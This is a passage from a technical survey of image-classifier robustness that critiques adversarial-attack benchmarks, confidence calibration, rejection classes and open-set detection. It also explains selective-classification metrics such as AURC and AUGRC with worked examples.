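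The robust networks' advantage was smaller against an attack called Squares, which uses only a network's outputs. The robust networks' average confidences changed little, while those of the ordinary networks varied widely. But ordinary networks could match or exceed the robust networks' accuracy on these images. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks had adapted too closely to the kind of alteration used in training.

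Some of the difference in average confidence may come from the scale of the networks' logits. Four networks, from two unusual designs, had low confidence in both right and wrong answers, whether or not their training included altered images. One of the designs normalises its features and final weights, which limits the size of the logits. Grabinski and colleagues did not adjust the softmax outputs, so their averages also reflect each network's logit scale.

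Their calibration figures need even more care. They report an average calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 0.19 for robust ones. Under the usual definition, calibration error can't exceed

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \bar c_{\text{right}}) + \text{error rate} \times \bar c_{\text{wrong}}$$

A network that is right 90% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.9 on its correct answers, therefore has a calibration error of at most 0.19. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually do at least that well, so 0.67 must come from a different version of the measure. Their general formula includes an exponent that can give large gaps extra weight, which may explain the high value. The figures shouldn't be compared with calibration errors from other papers.

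Grabinski and colleagues also disagree with Corbière and colleagues about why confidences on right and wrong answers overlap. Corbière and colleagues attribute the overlap to measuring confidence by the largest probability, which is high by design even on errors. Grabinski and colleagues regard it as a sign of poor calibration, which better network components can reduce. In their examples, a different way of shrinking the internal image and a learnable activation function both kept confidence high on right answers and lower on wrong ones.

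Their examples show that the overlap can shrink, but calibration can't be the whole explanation. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7, so right and wrong answers still overlap there. On unaltered images, the robust networks were less confident, but their confidence was no better on average at separating right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the two components is also limited, since only one of the leaderboard's networks used an activation function other than ReLU.

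In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) offer an explanation for the result on unaltered images. They measured each image's distance from the decision boundary, meaning the smallest pixel change that would alter the network's answer. Adversarial training made both right and wrong answers harder to change. It raised the median distance from 8.91 to 33.38 ten-thousandths for right answers and from 1.67 to 4.91 for wrong ones. The probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one stayed almost the same, at 0.825 compared with 0.829.

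Yan and Weng therefore changed the training to push right answers away from the boundary and pull wrong ones towards it. This reduced the share of errors accepted at a 95% threshold by up to 21.62% compared with earlier methods. Their score is a distance, not a probability, so its average over errors is not a meaningful equivalent of mean confidence.

### DEEPSEC and the two averages over errors

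DEEPSEC, a platform released in 2019 for comparing attacks and defences, rated attacks by the two averages over errors. It rated an attack more favourably for a high average confidence of adversarial class (ACAC) and a low average confidence of true class (ACTC). Marchetti and Ho (2022), in *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack*, reran two of DEEPSEC's attacks, CW2 on a digit network and PGD on a CIFAR-10 network.

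| Attack | Source | Misclassified | ACAC | ACTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW2 | DEEPSEC | 99.7% | 0.326 | 0.318 |
| CW2 | Rerun | 99.8% | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| PGD | DEEPSEC | 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| PGD | Rerun | 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Both attacks succeed almost every time, but CW2 produces errors with low confidence and PGD produces errors with near certainty. The attacks were run on different networks, and they also have different aims. CW2 looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so the wrong class barely overtakes the right one. PGD keeps increasing the network's loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, even after the image is misclassified. A low average confidence in the wrong class (ACAC) can therefore mean that the attack stopped early, so it is weak evidence that the network tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

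For CW2, the ACTC adds useful information. With an ACAC of 0.320, the ACTC could have been anything from 0 to 0.320, so a value of 0.312 means that the classifier gave the right digit nearly as much confidence as the wrong one. For PGD, an ACAC of 1.000 already forces the ACTC to zero.

Marchetti and Ho also ran PGD on a wider network, letting each pixel change by up to 8 instead of DEEPSEC's default of 0.1. They probably meant 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the platform's pixels run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 allowed any change. The altered images had a structural similarity of 0.000 to the originals. The ACTC was 0.002, but if the images no longer resembled the originals, they had no true class in which to measure confidence.

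DEEPSEC allowed changes of up to 0.6. In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, Nicholas Carlini points out that a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey. Several of his points about success rates and defences also apply to the two confidence averages, which he does not discuss.

Most importantly, security depends on the worst case. Suppose three attacks succeed against one defence 10%, 10% and 90% of the time, and against another 40% of the time each. The first defence has the better average, but an attacker would use the third attack. Confidence averages have the same weakness. If one attack on a network produces errors with confidence 0.32 and another with confidence 1.00, the average of 0.66 describes neither. A better summary would count an image as a confident error if any tested attack makes the network wrong at or above the stated confidence level.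 This can still miss errors that an untested attack would cause.

DEEPSEC also computed success rates on different subsets of images, which makes the rates hard to compare. One attack fooled 39% of 134 images (about 52) and another fooled 16.3% of 1,000 (163), so the attack with the higher rate fooled fewer images. The problem is worse for ACAC and ACTC, which average only over errors. Two networks nearly always make different errors, so their averages cover different images even when the test is run correctly. Dividing by all tested images, as the confident error rate does, avoids this.

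DEEPSEC also didn't report random variation in its results. When Carlini ran one of its attacks 16 times, the success rate had a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so two runs could easily differ by 10 points. Marchetti and Ho's confidence averages came within 0.006 of the originals, which is reassuring, but a single rerun of two attacks can't show how much such averages usually vary. They will vary most when a network makes few errors.

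DEEPSEC also made its altered images on undefended networks and reused them on defended ones. Goodfellow and colleagues' figures of 89.4% and 40.9% for one network show how much it can matter which network the images were made to fool. Confidence measured on reused images has the same problem. Carlini's complaints about faulty code and training settings, by contrast, concern DEEPSEC's particular results, not the use of averages.

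Recent results still depend on the choice of attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that scales down some of a network's features more than others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 47.51% to 57.01% under a long PGD attack but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Scaling down late features also tends to shrink the logits, which lowers confidence much as a higher temperature does. Lower mean confidence on errors would therefore be weak evidence of better error detection here, unless the tester refitted the temperature.

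### When the attack affects uncertainty

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that on several datasets, CLIP was both less accurate and less uncertain on altered images than on the originals. On CIFAR-10, this happened with pixel changes of at most 1/255 of the range.

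Their remedy uses the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards. They turn the similarity s_k between the image and class k into an amount of evidence, and compute one kind of uncertainty from the total over C classes:

$$\alpha_k = e^{(s_k+1)/\tau}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{C}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_C + C}$$

The constant τ sets the scale. With ten classes, total evidence of 10 gives an uncertainty of 0.5 and total evidence of 990 gives 0.01, even if the softmax probabilities are the same. Lu and colleagues trained CLIP both to restore the right answer on an altered image and to keep the evidence for all the classes close to that on the original. After this training, uncertainty was higher on altered images than on unaltered ones, and accuracy under attack remained competitive with other methods.

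An attacker can also target the probabilities directly. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tested attacks on entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities. An adversarially trained network did poorly against them, even though it was nominally robust to standard attacks, which try to change the classifier's answer. The paper attributes the poor result to weaknesses in the network's calibration.

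A proof can limit the worst case, which testing more attacks can't settle. *CalCErt* (2026) computes upper bounds on the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin when someone alters medical images. Each bound combines the gap measured on a sample, an allowance for sampling error and a limit on how fast the network's confidence can change as the image changes. The bounds were tight enough to be informative across 220 combinations of task, alteration and network.

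A bound for each bin is more useful here than one for the overall calibration error, because it also limits confident errors. Suppose the answers with confidence above 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.95, and the bound guarantees that their accuracy is within 0.10 of that average. Then at least 85% of those answers are right, so at most 15% are confident errors.

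## Experiments with classifiers that have a rejection class

A classifier with a rejection class can label an input "none of these" instead of assigning it to a known class. How well this works depends largely on which examples developers use to train the extra class, since they can't collect every kind of unknown input. Researchers have measured how many errors such a class catches, how many right answers it replaces with rejections, and whether it rejects kinds of input that were missing from its training.

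### Training the extra class

A classifier with a rejection class has K + 1 outputs, one for each of the K known classes and one for images it should reject. Developers label every training image it should reject with the extra class and train on all images with the usual loss, −log p(true class). *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes this as an extension of an older method that gives "none of these" a constant logit. With the extra class, the network learns to compute that logit for each image.

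Suppose a fox gets logits of 9 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for toad and 11 for rejection. The rejection class has a probability of 0.88, so the network rejects the fox. If confidence were computed over the three animal classes alone, it would be 0.999 for "cat", and the fox would pass almost any threshold.

A developer can adjust a confidence threshold after training. *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (Abbasi and Gagné, 2017) applied a threshold to the average confidence of a group of networks, which was lower on altered images because the networks tended to disagree about them. Raising the threshold rejected more altered images but also more ordinary ones. An extra class needs no threshold, but the training examples and their weights determine how readily the network rejects inputs. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) weights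 each class according to its number of training images, so that a large rejection class doesn't dominate training.

The method also assumes, as *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) points out, that the extra examples represent the unknown classes well enough.

### Four sets of training examples

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, tested this assumption with three networks: LeNet on MNIST digits, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. They trained the rejection class on four different sets of examples:

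- **Altered images**, made by an attack that takes many small steps.
- **Unknown images** from another collection. These were printed letters for the digit network, CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10, and shrunken ImageNet photographs for CIFAR-100. Abbasi and colleagues removed classes that overlapped with the known ones.
- **Blends**, each the average of two similar images from different known classes. They were meant to cover the areas near the boundaries between classes.
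- **Unknown images and blends** together.

The test included altered images made using a separate plain network, so the attacks did not account for the rejection class. Most attacks had 2,000 images, but C&W, which searches for small changes that cause an error, had only 200, so each C&W image accounts for half a percentage point. Another attack, DeepFool, moves an image just across the nearest class boundary.

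The table shows the CIFAR-10 results as percentages right / rejected / wrong. The column headings name the examples used to train the rejection class.

| Test images | No rejection class | Altered | Unknown | Blends | Unknown and blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.5 / – / 9.5 | 91.7 / 0.1 / 8.2 | 88.6 / 5.7 / 5.7 | 90.4 / 1.6 / 8.1 | 86.7 / 8.7 / 4.6 |
| Unknown (CIFAR-100) | 0 / – / 100 | 0 / 0.8 / 99.2 | 0 / 95.4 / 4.6 | 0 / 5.0 / 95.0 | 0 / 96.2 / 3.8 |
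| Altered, one step | 36.2 / – / 63.8 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 31.9 / 36.8 / 31.3 | 39.0 / 6.9 / 54.1 | 29.5 / 45.1 / 25.4 |
| Altered, one step to a chosen class | 36.2 / – / 63.8 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 27.2 / 41.1 / 31.8 | 33.5 / 7.3 / 59.2 | 24.4 / 51.3 / 24.3 |
| Altered, many steps | 51.2 / – / 48.8 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 54.3 / 12.9 / 32.8 | 59.2 / 5.1 / 35.7 | 50.3 / 24.8 / 25.0 |
| Altered, DeepFool | 56.8 / – / 43.2 | 46.5 / 14.1 / 39.4 | 44.2 / 33.2 / 22.6 | 54.5 / 5.2 / 40.4 | 42.8 / 40.3 / 16.9 |
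| Altered, C&W | 42.5 / – / 57.5 | 44.5 / 1.5 / 54.0 | 46.5 / 18.5 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 8.0 / 43.5 | 39.0 / 39.5 / 21.5 |

The network trained to reject altered images recognised the attack it was trained on and two closely related ones, but almost nothing else. It rejected fewer than 1% of the unknown images. Its perfect scores also had a drawback, because it rejected all the many-step images, about half of which the plain network had classified correctly.

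Combining unknown images with blends gave the lowest error rate everywhere except on those three attacks. The other two networks show a similar pattern:

| Test images | Digits, no rejection class | Digits, unknown and blends | CIFAR-100, no rejection class | CIFAR-100, unknown and blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.5 / – / 0.5 | 99.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 75.5 / – / 24.5 | 73.4 / 5.0 / 21.6 |
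| Unknown | 0 / – / 100 | 0 / 99.98 / 0.02 | 0 / – / 100 | 0 / 97.3 / 2.7 |
| Altered, many steps | 25.9 / – / 74.1 | 0.01 / 99.9 / 0.1 | 22.2 / – / 77.8 | 16.8 / 45.8 / 37.5 |
| Altered, DeepFool | 1.9 / – / 98.1 | 5.4 / 89.8 / 4.8 | 77.2 / – / 22.8 | 66.3 / 15.3 / 18.4 |
| Altered, C&W | 22.5 / – / 77.5 | 7.5 / 77.5 / 15.0 | 74.5 / – / 25.5 | 60.5 / 25.5 / 14.0 |

An attacker who knows the network can try to avoid the rejection class. In *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) tested a simple attack, limited to two steps, on networks whose rejection class was trained on unknown images. It succeeded on 37% of digits and 49% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92% and 89% for plain networks. They acknowledge that more steps can raise the success rates, so these figures don't show that the networks would resist a longer attack.

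### Fewer errors or more rejections

A lower error rate can come from more right answers, more rejections or both. On the many-step CIFAR-10 images, the network trained with blends had an error rate 13.1 points lower than the plain network. Right answers rose by 8.0 points, and rejections accounted for the other 5.1. On the DeepFool images, training with both unknown images and blends cut the error rate by 26.3 points, but right answers fell by 14.0 points and the network rejected 40.3% of the images.

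The difference is even greater in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018), a companion paper by Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues. Averaged over five attacks, the error rate on altered digits fell from 81% to 4%, but the share of right answers also fell, from 19% to 3%, because the network rejected 93% of the images. This is a good result if a person can read the rejected digits, but worse than before if the system has to read them itself.

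The rejection class also loses some correct answers on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, training on both unknown images and blends reduced errors by 4.9 points and correct answers by 3.9 points. If the penalty is 1 for an error and ρ for a rejection, the total penalty per 100 images is 9.5 for the plain network and 4.6 + 8.7ρ for the network with a rejection class. The rejection class is therefore worthwhile on these images if ρ is below about 0.56. Training on unknown images alone raises that limit to about 0.66, since the network then rejects fewer images for each error it removes.

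These are net changes between separately trained networks, so they don't reveal how many of the plain network's errors the rejection class caught.

### The confidence of the remaining errors

The three rates don't measure confidence. If 25% of altered images are still misclassified, the confident error rate at a threshold of 0.9 could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. The range is much narrower for the unknown CIFAR-100 images, where the total error rate is below 4%.

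Abbasi and Gagné report that the plain networks' average confidence on unknown images was about 86% for printed letters and 91% for CIFAR-100 photographs. They don't report the average confidence for the few unknown images that their rejection class missed.

A comparison by Abbasi and colleagues suggests that a rejection class can remove most errors without making the rest less confident. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with unknown images and blends, accepted 3.79% of the CIFAR-100 images, and 3.71% of the images were errors with a confidence above 50%. About 98% of its remaining errors were therefore above that threshold, compared with 97% for the plain network. The remaining errors were no less confident by this measure, although 50% is a low threshold.

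A useful report would add the mean confidence on errors and the confident error rate at two or three confidence thresholds. For altered images, it could also give the probability of the true class. Average confidence on errors can fall just because the rejection class takes a share of the probability. For example, if a wrong class has 0.60 and rejection has 0.35, the wrong class would have 0.92 among the known classes alone. It is therefore worth computing the average both with the rejection class included and over the known classes alone.

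### A test for choosing outside images

Abbasi and colleagues propose a simple way to choose unknown images for training. They run the plain network on a candidate collection and count how many images it confidently assigns to each known class. They call the collection representative if these errors are spread evenly across the classes. If the errors fall in a few classes, a network trained with the collection may learn to reject only the unknown images it would otherwise assign to those classes.

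For CIFAR-10, they compared SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, with CIFAR-100. The plain network put most of the SVHN photographs into five of the ten classes and spread the CIFAR-100 photographs more evenly. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, they compared scenes from the LSUN collection with shrunken ImageNet photographs, which gave the more even spread. The table gives the percentage of each test set that the networks rejected when trained without blends.

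| Test images | CIFAR-10 network, trained to reject house numbers | CIFAR-10 network, trained to reject CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 network, trained to reject scenes | CIFAR-100 network, trained to reject ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, unaltered | 0.07 | 5.7 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| House numbers | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0 | 23.6 |
| Scenes | 0 | 85.7 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 | 95.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 0.6 | 65.0 | 28.8 | 97.4 |

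The more evenly spread collection was much better in both cases, but it also made the network reject more known images. These are only two comparisons, and evenness may not be the whole reason. CIFAR-100 photographs also resemble CIFAR-10 photographs in size and style, so the network has to learn finer differences to reject them.

An even spread isn't enough. The ImageNet photographs passed the test for CIFAR-100, but the network trained on them rejected less than a quarter of the house numbers. Adding blends lowered the rejection rate to 16%.

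*Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets* (2019) replaces the visual check with numerical measures. It also shows that the choice of outside training images matters for networks without a rejection class, which can instead learn to give outside images low confidence. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, a CIFAR-10 network of this kind accepted 75% of unknown images of kinds not used in training when its outside training images were house numbers, but 26% when they came from CIFAR-100.

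### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved unrecognisable patterns that a network classified with high confidence. They added 6,000 of these patterns to the MNIST digits as an eleventh class for rejection, trained a new network and searched for patterns that fooled it. They then added 1,000 more patterns and repeated the process until they had 15 networks, including the original.

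The search kept finding patterns that fooled the networks. The median confidence on these patterns was 99.99% for the original network and more than 97% for 12 of the 14 retrained ones. The other two medians were 73% and 76%, but later networks were as easy to fool as before. By the last round, about a quarter of the training images were in the rejection class, and the median was 99.15%. The error rate on real digits stayed at about 1% throughout, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the problem.

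On ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence that a new search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had added 9,000 patterns as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class. They suspect that patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

The network seems to have learned to recognise the style of the patterns. It assigned 45 of 70 pictures from another source to the new class. These pictures came from a website that uses the same kind of pattern generator, but people had bred them to look like real objects. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned general features of such patterns. But for a user who wants the objects named, those 45 are wrong rejections. The low median also comes from a single search method with a fixed number of attempts, so a longer or different search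 might still have fooled the network.

### An extra class or even outputs

Abbasi and colleagues found that their rejection class usually beat two threshold methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it had learned from real outside images and the other methods had not. Dhamija and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same outside images to networks with and without an extra class. Their alternative has only the K known outputs and trains them to be even on outside images:

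$$\text{loss}(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\ -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outside image} \end{cases}$$

For an image from outside the known classes, the entropic open-set loss is smallest when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. A variant, the objectosphere loss, also pushes that image's feature vector towards zero and keeps the feature vectors of known images above a minimum length. If the final layer has no bias terms, a zero feature vector gives zero logits and therefore equal probabilities.

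Dhamija and colleagues argue that an extra class forces all unknown inputs into one region of the feature space, even those that resemble a known class. If the network is instead trained to give every known class equal probability on unknown inputs, an unknown letter can share features with a known digit as long as the feature values are small.

They trained a digit network with handwritten Latin letters as outside images and tested it on Devanagari characters. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with half of the CIFAR-100 class groups as outside images, and tested it on the other half. The table shows the percentage of known images that each network classified correctly at thresholds that let through 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the unknown images.

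| Training | Devanagari, 0.1% | 1% | 10% | CIFAR-100, 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known images only | 0 | 7.8 | 90.1 | 7.1 | 23.4 | 51.4 |
| Extra class | 44.0 | 75.3 | 93.1 | 16.0 | 34.3 | 60.5 |
| Even outputs | 87.5 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 58.6 |
| Even outputs and small features | 91.1 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 18.7 | 36.0 | 63.5 |
| The same, with confidence multiplied by feature length | – | – | – | 25.8 | 43.3 | 66.5 |

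On digits, even outputs did much better than the extra class, especially when few unknown images were allowed through, but that network's two features left little room for a separate rejection region. On ResNet-18, which had 1,024 features, the extra class was about as good as even outputs alone. On house numbers, even outputs alone did worse than training on known images only at all four levels tested, and the extra class did slightly better than both. Most of the advantage on ResNet-18 therefore came from using the length of the features.

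The two methods also leave different kinds of error. In a plot of the digit network's two features, many Devanagari characters fell in the rejection region, but others lay deep inside the digit regions and got high probabilities for those digits. Training for even outputs targets confidence directly, and it raised the average entropy on Devanagari characters from 0.32 to 1.98, where 2.30 means perfectly even probabilities.

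*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) also found that the extra class did worse than even outputs in all its ImageNet tests. The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, since the extra class used weights that reduced the influence of the outside images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a CIFAR-10 network to give even outputs on outside images lowered its accuracy on changed images of known classes by more than 10%.

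### How far rejection carries over

Recent tests of rejection classes have produced sharply different results. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the rejection class. The classifier was good at rejecting bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not at rejecting hamsters and mice. They conclude that a rejection class works only if its training examples resemble the unknown inputs the classifier will encounter.

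The experiment is deliberately small, and its two rejected classes are a poor sample of the inputs a classifier should reject. Li and colleagues also measured similarity between class names rather than images, so "mouse" may count as close to "keyboard" because it can mean the computer accessory, although the photographs show the animal.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, got nearly perfect results with the same type of network, pretrained on ImageNet. The network classified photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. Shah added a sixth output for rejection, trained it on 1,600 varied photographs, and tested it on photographs of cars, textures and flowers from collections not used in training. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the leaves, the network accepted at most 0.1% of each unknown set. When Shah instead trained the network to give the five classes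 equal probabilities on the same 1,600 photographs, it accepted between 28% and 85%. Accuracy on the leaves was 94% with either method.

The extra class and the even-output method used the same unknown images, although Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound because it needs such images with labels. A more important difference is that Shah trained the extra class from the start but added the even-output training to a finished classifier, so part of the gap may come from the training schedule.

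The two results are compatible if successful rejection depends on where an unknown input lies between the known classes and the rejected examples. Apple leaves look much alike, so a network can learn to reject almost anything that isn't a leaf. It is much harder to learn what lies outside classes such as keyboards and porcupines, because they have little in common.

Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Training a digit network to reject letters also helped it reject photographs, but training it to reject photographs did not help it reject letters. It is therefore usually better to train with outside images that resemble the known classes. Even so, rejection can fail on images that look nothing like the known classes, as it did when the CIFAR-100 network accepted most house numbers.

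Developers can check for this before deployment by withholding some of the outside classes from training and then testing the classifier on them. Dhamija and colleagues suggest this method for choosing training settings. The withheld classes should include some that are close to the known ones. For a classifier of leaf diseases, cars and flowers are an easy test. Leaves with an unlisted disease would be a much harder one, and the original apple-leaf collection contains rarer labels that Shah removed.

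## Benchmarks with real unknown classes and changed conditions

Some benchmarks use only lookalikes as unknown inputs, such as birds of species the classifier never learned. Others keep the classes the same and change the conditions, for example by blurring the photographs or using scans from a different hospital, so every image still belongs to a class the classifier learned. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls the introduction of new classes semantic shift and a change in conditions covariate shift.

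### Unknown birds and aircraft

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on three image sets in which the unknown classes look like the known ones. The first had 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, and the second had 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants. The third had 500 known ImageNet classes and 49,000 images of other classes that are hard to tell from them. The main tests used DINOv2, an image network that learned its features without labels, with a single linear layer added to choose the class.

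Their metric covers only the unknown inputs on which the classifier is confident. With c for the confidence before any rejection,

$$\text{HC-FKAR} = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with } c \ge 0.9 \text{ accepted as known}}{\text{unknown inputs with } c \ge 0.9}$$

The letters stand for "high-confidence false known acceptance rate". If no unknown input reaches 0.9, the metric is undefined.

With a confidence threshold, the bird classifier accepted 16.3% of all unknown birds and 44.2% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. Both figures count the same birds. If the threshold were 0.9 or lower, every bird with a confidence of 0.9 or more would pass it, and HC-FKAR would be 100%. Since it is 44.2%, the threshold must be above 0.9, and so must the confidence of every accepted bird. The accepted birds are therefore 16.3% of all unknown birds and 44.2% of the confident ones, which gives

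$$\text{share of unknown birds with } c \ge 0.9 = \frac{0.163}{0.442} \approx 0.37$$

About 37% of the unknown birds reached a confidence of 0.9, and the threshold rejected a little over half of those. The error rate and the confident error rate on unknown birds are both 16.3%, because every error was confident.

HC-FKAR doesn't measure how many confident unknown inputs there were, so, like the confident share of errors, it can be high for a classifier that makes few confident errors.

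This matters for Chen and colleagues' most striking comparison, in which they replaced an older encoder, ResNet-50, with the stronger DINOv2 to classify aircraft. Known accuracy, the share of known aircraft that the classifier both accepted and named correctly, rose from 0.101 to 0.495, but HC-FKAR also rose, from 0.484 to 0.869. They conclude that better features can make the problem worse.

The figures show that a stronger encoder doesn't remove the problem. It's less clear whether the stronger encoder made the problem worse, because the encoder also changes how many unknown aircraft reach 0.9. With DINOv2, about 36% of them did, by the same division as for the birds. The two classifiers also used their default thresholds, which may reject very different shares of the known aircraft. The ResNet-50 classifier rejected or misnamed nine in ten known aircraft, and a classifier that rejects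 nearly everything will also accept few unknown ones.

### Comparing at equal rejection of known inputs

The threshold strongly affected the results for the ViM score, which combines logits with internal features. At the default threshold, ViM's HC-FKAR on aircraft was only 0.029, but it rejected 83.7% of the known aircraft. At a threshold that rejected 69.8% of them, its HC-FKAR was 0.097.

Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with each set to reject the same share of known inputs. Their method, EGUR-A, checks whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class to accept the input. It measures how close the input's features are to training images of that class, whether another class is about as close, how many of the nearest training images belong to the predicted class, and how the distances to the class centres compare. EGUR-A bases the local risk on whichever of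 these measures supports the predicted class least. It then combines this risk with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training data.

The table gives HC-FKAR for three methods, followed by the share of all unknown inputs that each accepted.

| Test | Known inputs rejected | HC-FKAR: confidence | HC-FKAR: ViM | HC-FKAR: EGUR-A | Accepted: confidence | Accepted: ViM | Accepted: EGUR-A |
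|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 0.261 | 0.246 | 0.198 | 9.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 0.326 | 0.097 | 0.071 | 11.6% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 0.847 | 0.360 | 0.336 | 24.1% | 11.6% | 12.7% |

On birds, plain confidence accepted the fewest unknown inputs, but all of those it accepted were confident errors. EGUR-A accepted 11.6% of the unknown birds. Since 37% of the unknown birds reached a confidence of 0.9 and EGUR-A accepted 19.8% of those, about 7% of all unknown birds were confident errors and another 4% were less confident ones. EGUR-A is therefore the better choice if a person reviews every answer below 0.9, but plain confidence makes fewer errors if nobody reviews the answers.

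This metric also puts a confidence threshold at a disadvantage by design, because the threshold accepts the most confident inputs first. For a given number of accepted unknown inputs, no other method can have a higher HC-FKAR. ViM is a fairer comparison, and EGUR-A's lead over it is much smaller. On aircraft and ImageNet, ViM accepted slightly fewer unknown inputs overall than EGUR-A.

These results came with many wrong rejections. EGUR-A rejected 41% of the known birds and 70% of the known aircraft, and it accepted and correctly named only 27% of the known aircraft. To reject known birds at the same rate, plain confidence needed a threshold above 0.99, since even at that level its HC-FKAR was 0.708 rather than 1.

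### Risk, coverage and the area under the curve

AUROC, a more common measure, put the three methods in the opposite order on birds. It is the probability that a random known bird scores higher than a random unknown one, and it was 0.852 for confidence, 0.826 for ViM and 0.806 for EGUR-A. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs, and it covers all thresholds.

An invented example shows how such ranking metrics work. A cat-and-dog classifier is given five pictures, three from known classes and two from unknown ones. The table lists the pictures in order of the classifier's confidence, highest first. Each row gives the results when the classifier accepts that picture and all those above it.

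| Picture | Answer | Confidence | Right? | Errors among accepted | Errors among all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | dog | 0.98 | no | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Cat | cat | 0.95 | yes | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Dog | dog | 0.90 | yes | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Owl | cat | 0.70 | no | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dog | cat | 0.60 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.60 |

Selective risk is the share of errors among accepted inputs. The risk-coverage curve plots it against coverage, which rises from 0.2 to 1 in this table. The threshold decreases from left to right along the curve. If the classifier accepts nothing, the risk is undefined.

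The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarises the curve in one number. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, computes it as the average of the risks, where R_k is the share of errors among the k most confident inputs:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

For the five pictures, this is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.50 + 0.60)/5, or 0.59. Lower is better.

Even a perfect ranking can't bring AURC to zero here, because three of the answers are wrong. If the two right answers came first, the risks would be 0, 0, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60, and AURC would be 0.29. The excess AURC, 0.30, is the actual AURC minus this minimum. It should measure the quality of the ranking separately from the number of errors.

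Excess AURC doesn't quite isolate ranking quality, because it also depends on the number of errors. If a classifier makes one error on five inputs and gives it the highest confidence, the excess is 0.42. If it makes two errors and gives them the two highest confidences, the excess is 0.58, even though the rankings are equally bad, with every wrong answer above every right one.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) traces such problems to the way AURC weights errors. An error at the top of the list raises the risk at every coverage, and most where few inputs are accepted. In the example, the fox at the top contributes 0.46 of the total 0.59, while the dog at the bottom contributes 0.04.

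They propose dividing by all inputs at every step, as in the last column of the table. The average of that column is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, which is 0.32 here. The fox now contributes 0.20 and the last dog still contributes 0.04, so the top error counts five times as much as the bottom one instead of eleven times. For large test sets,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

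where a is the accuracy before any rejection, and AUROC is now the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers AUGRC. AURC can break this rule. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method with both higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A few confident errors were responsible, and the images concerned were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

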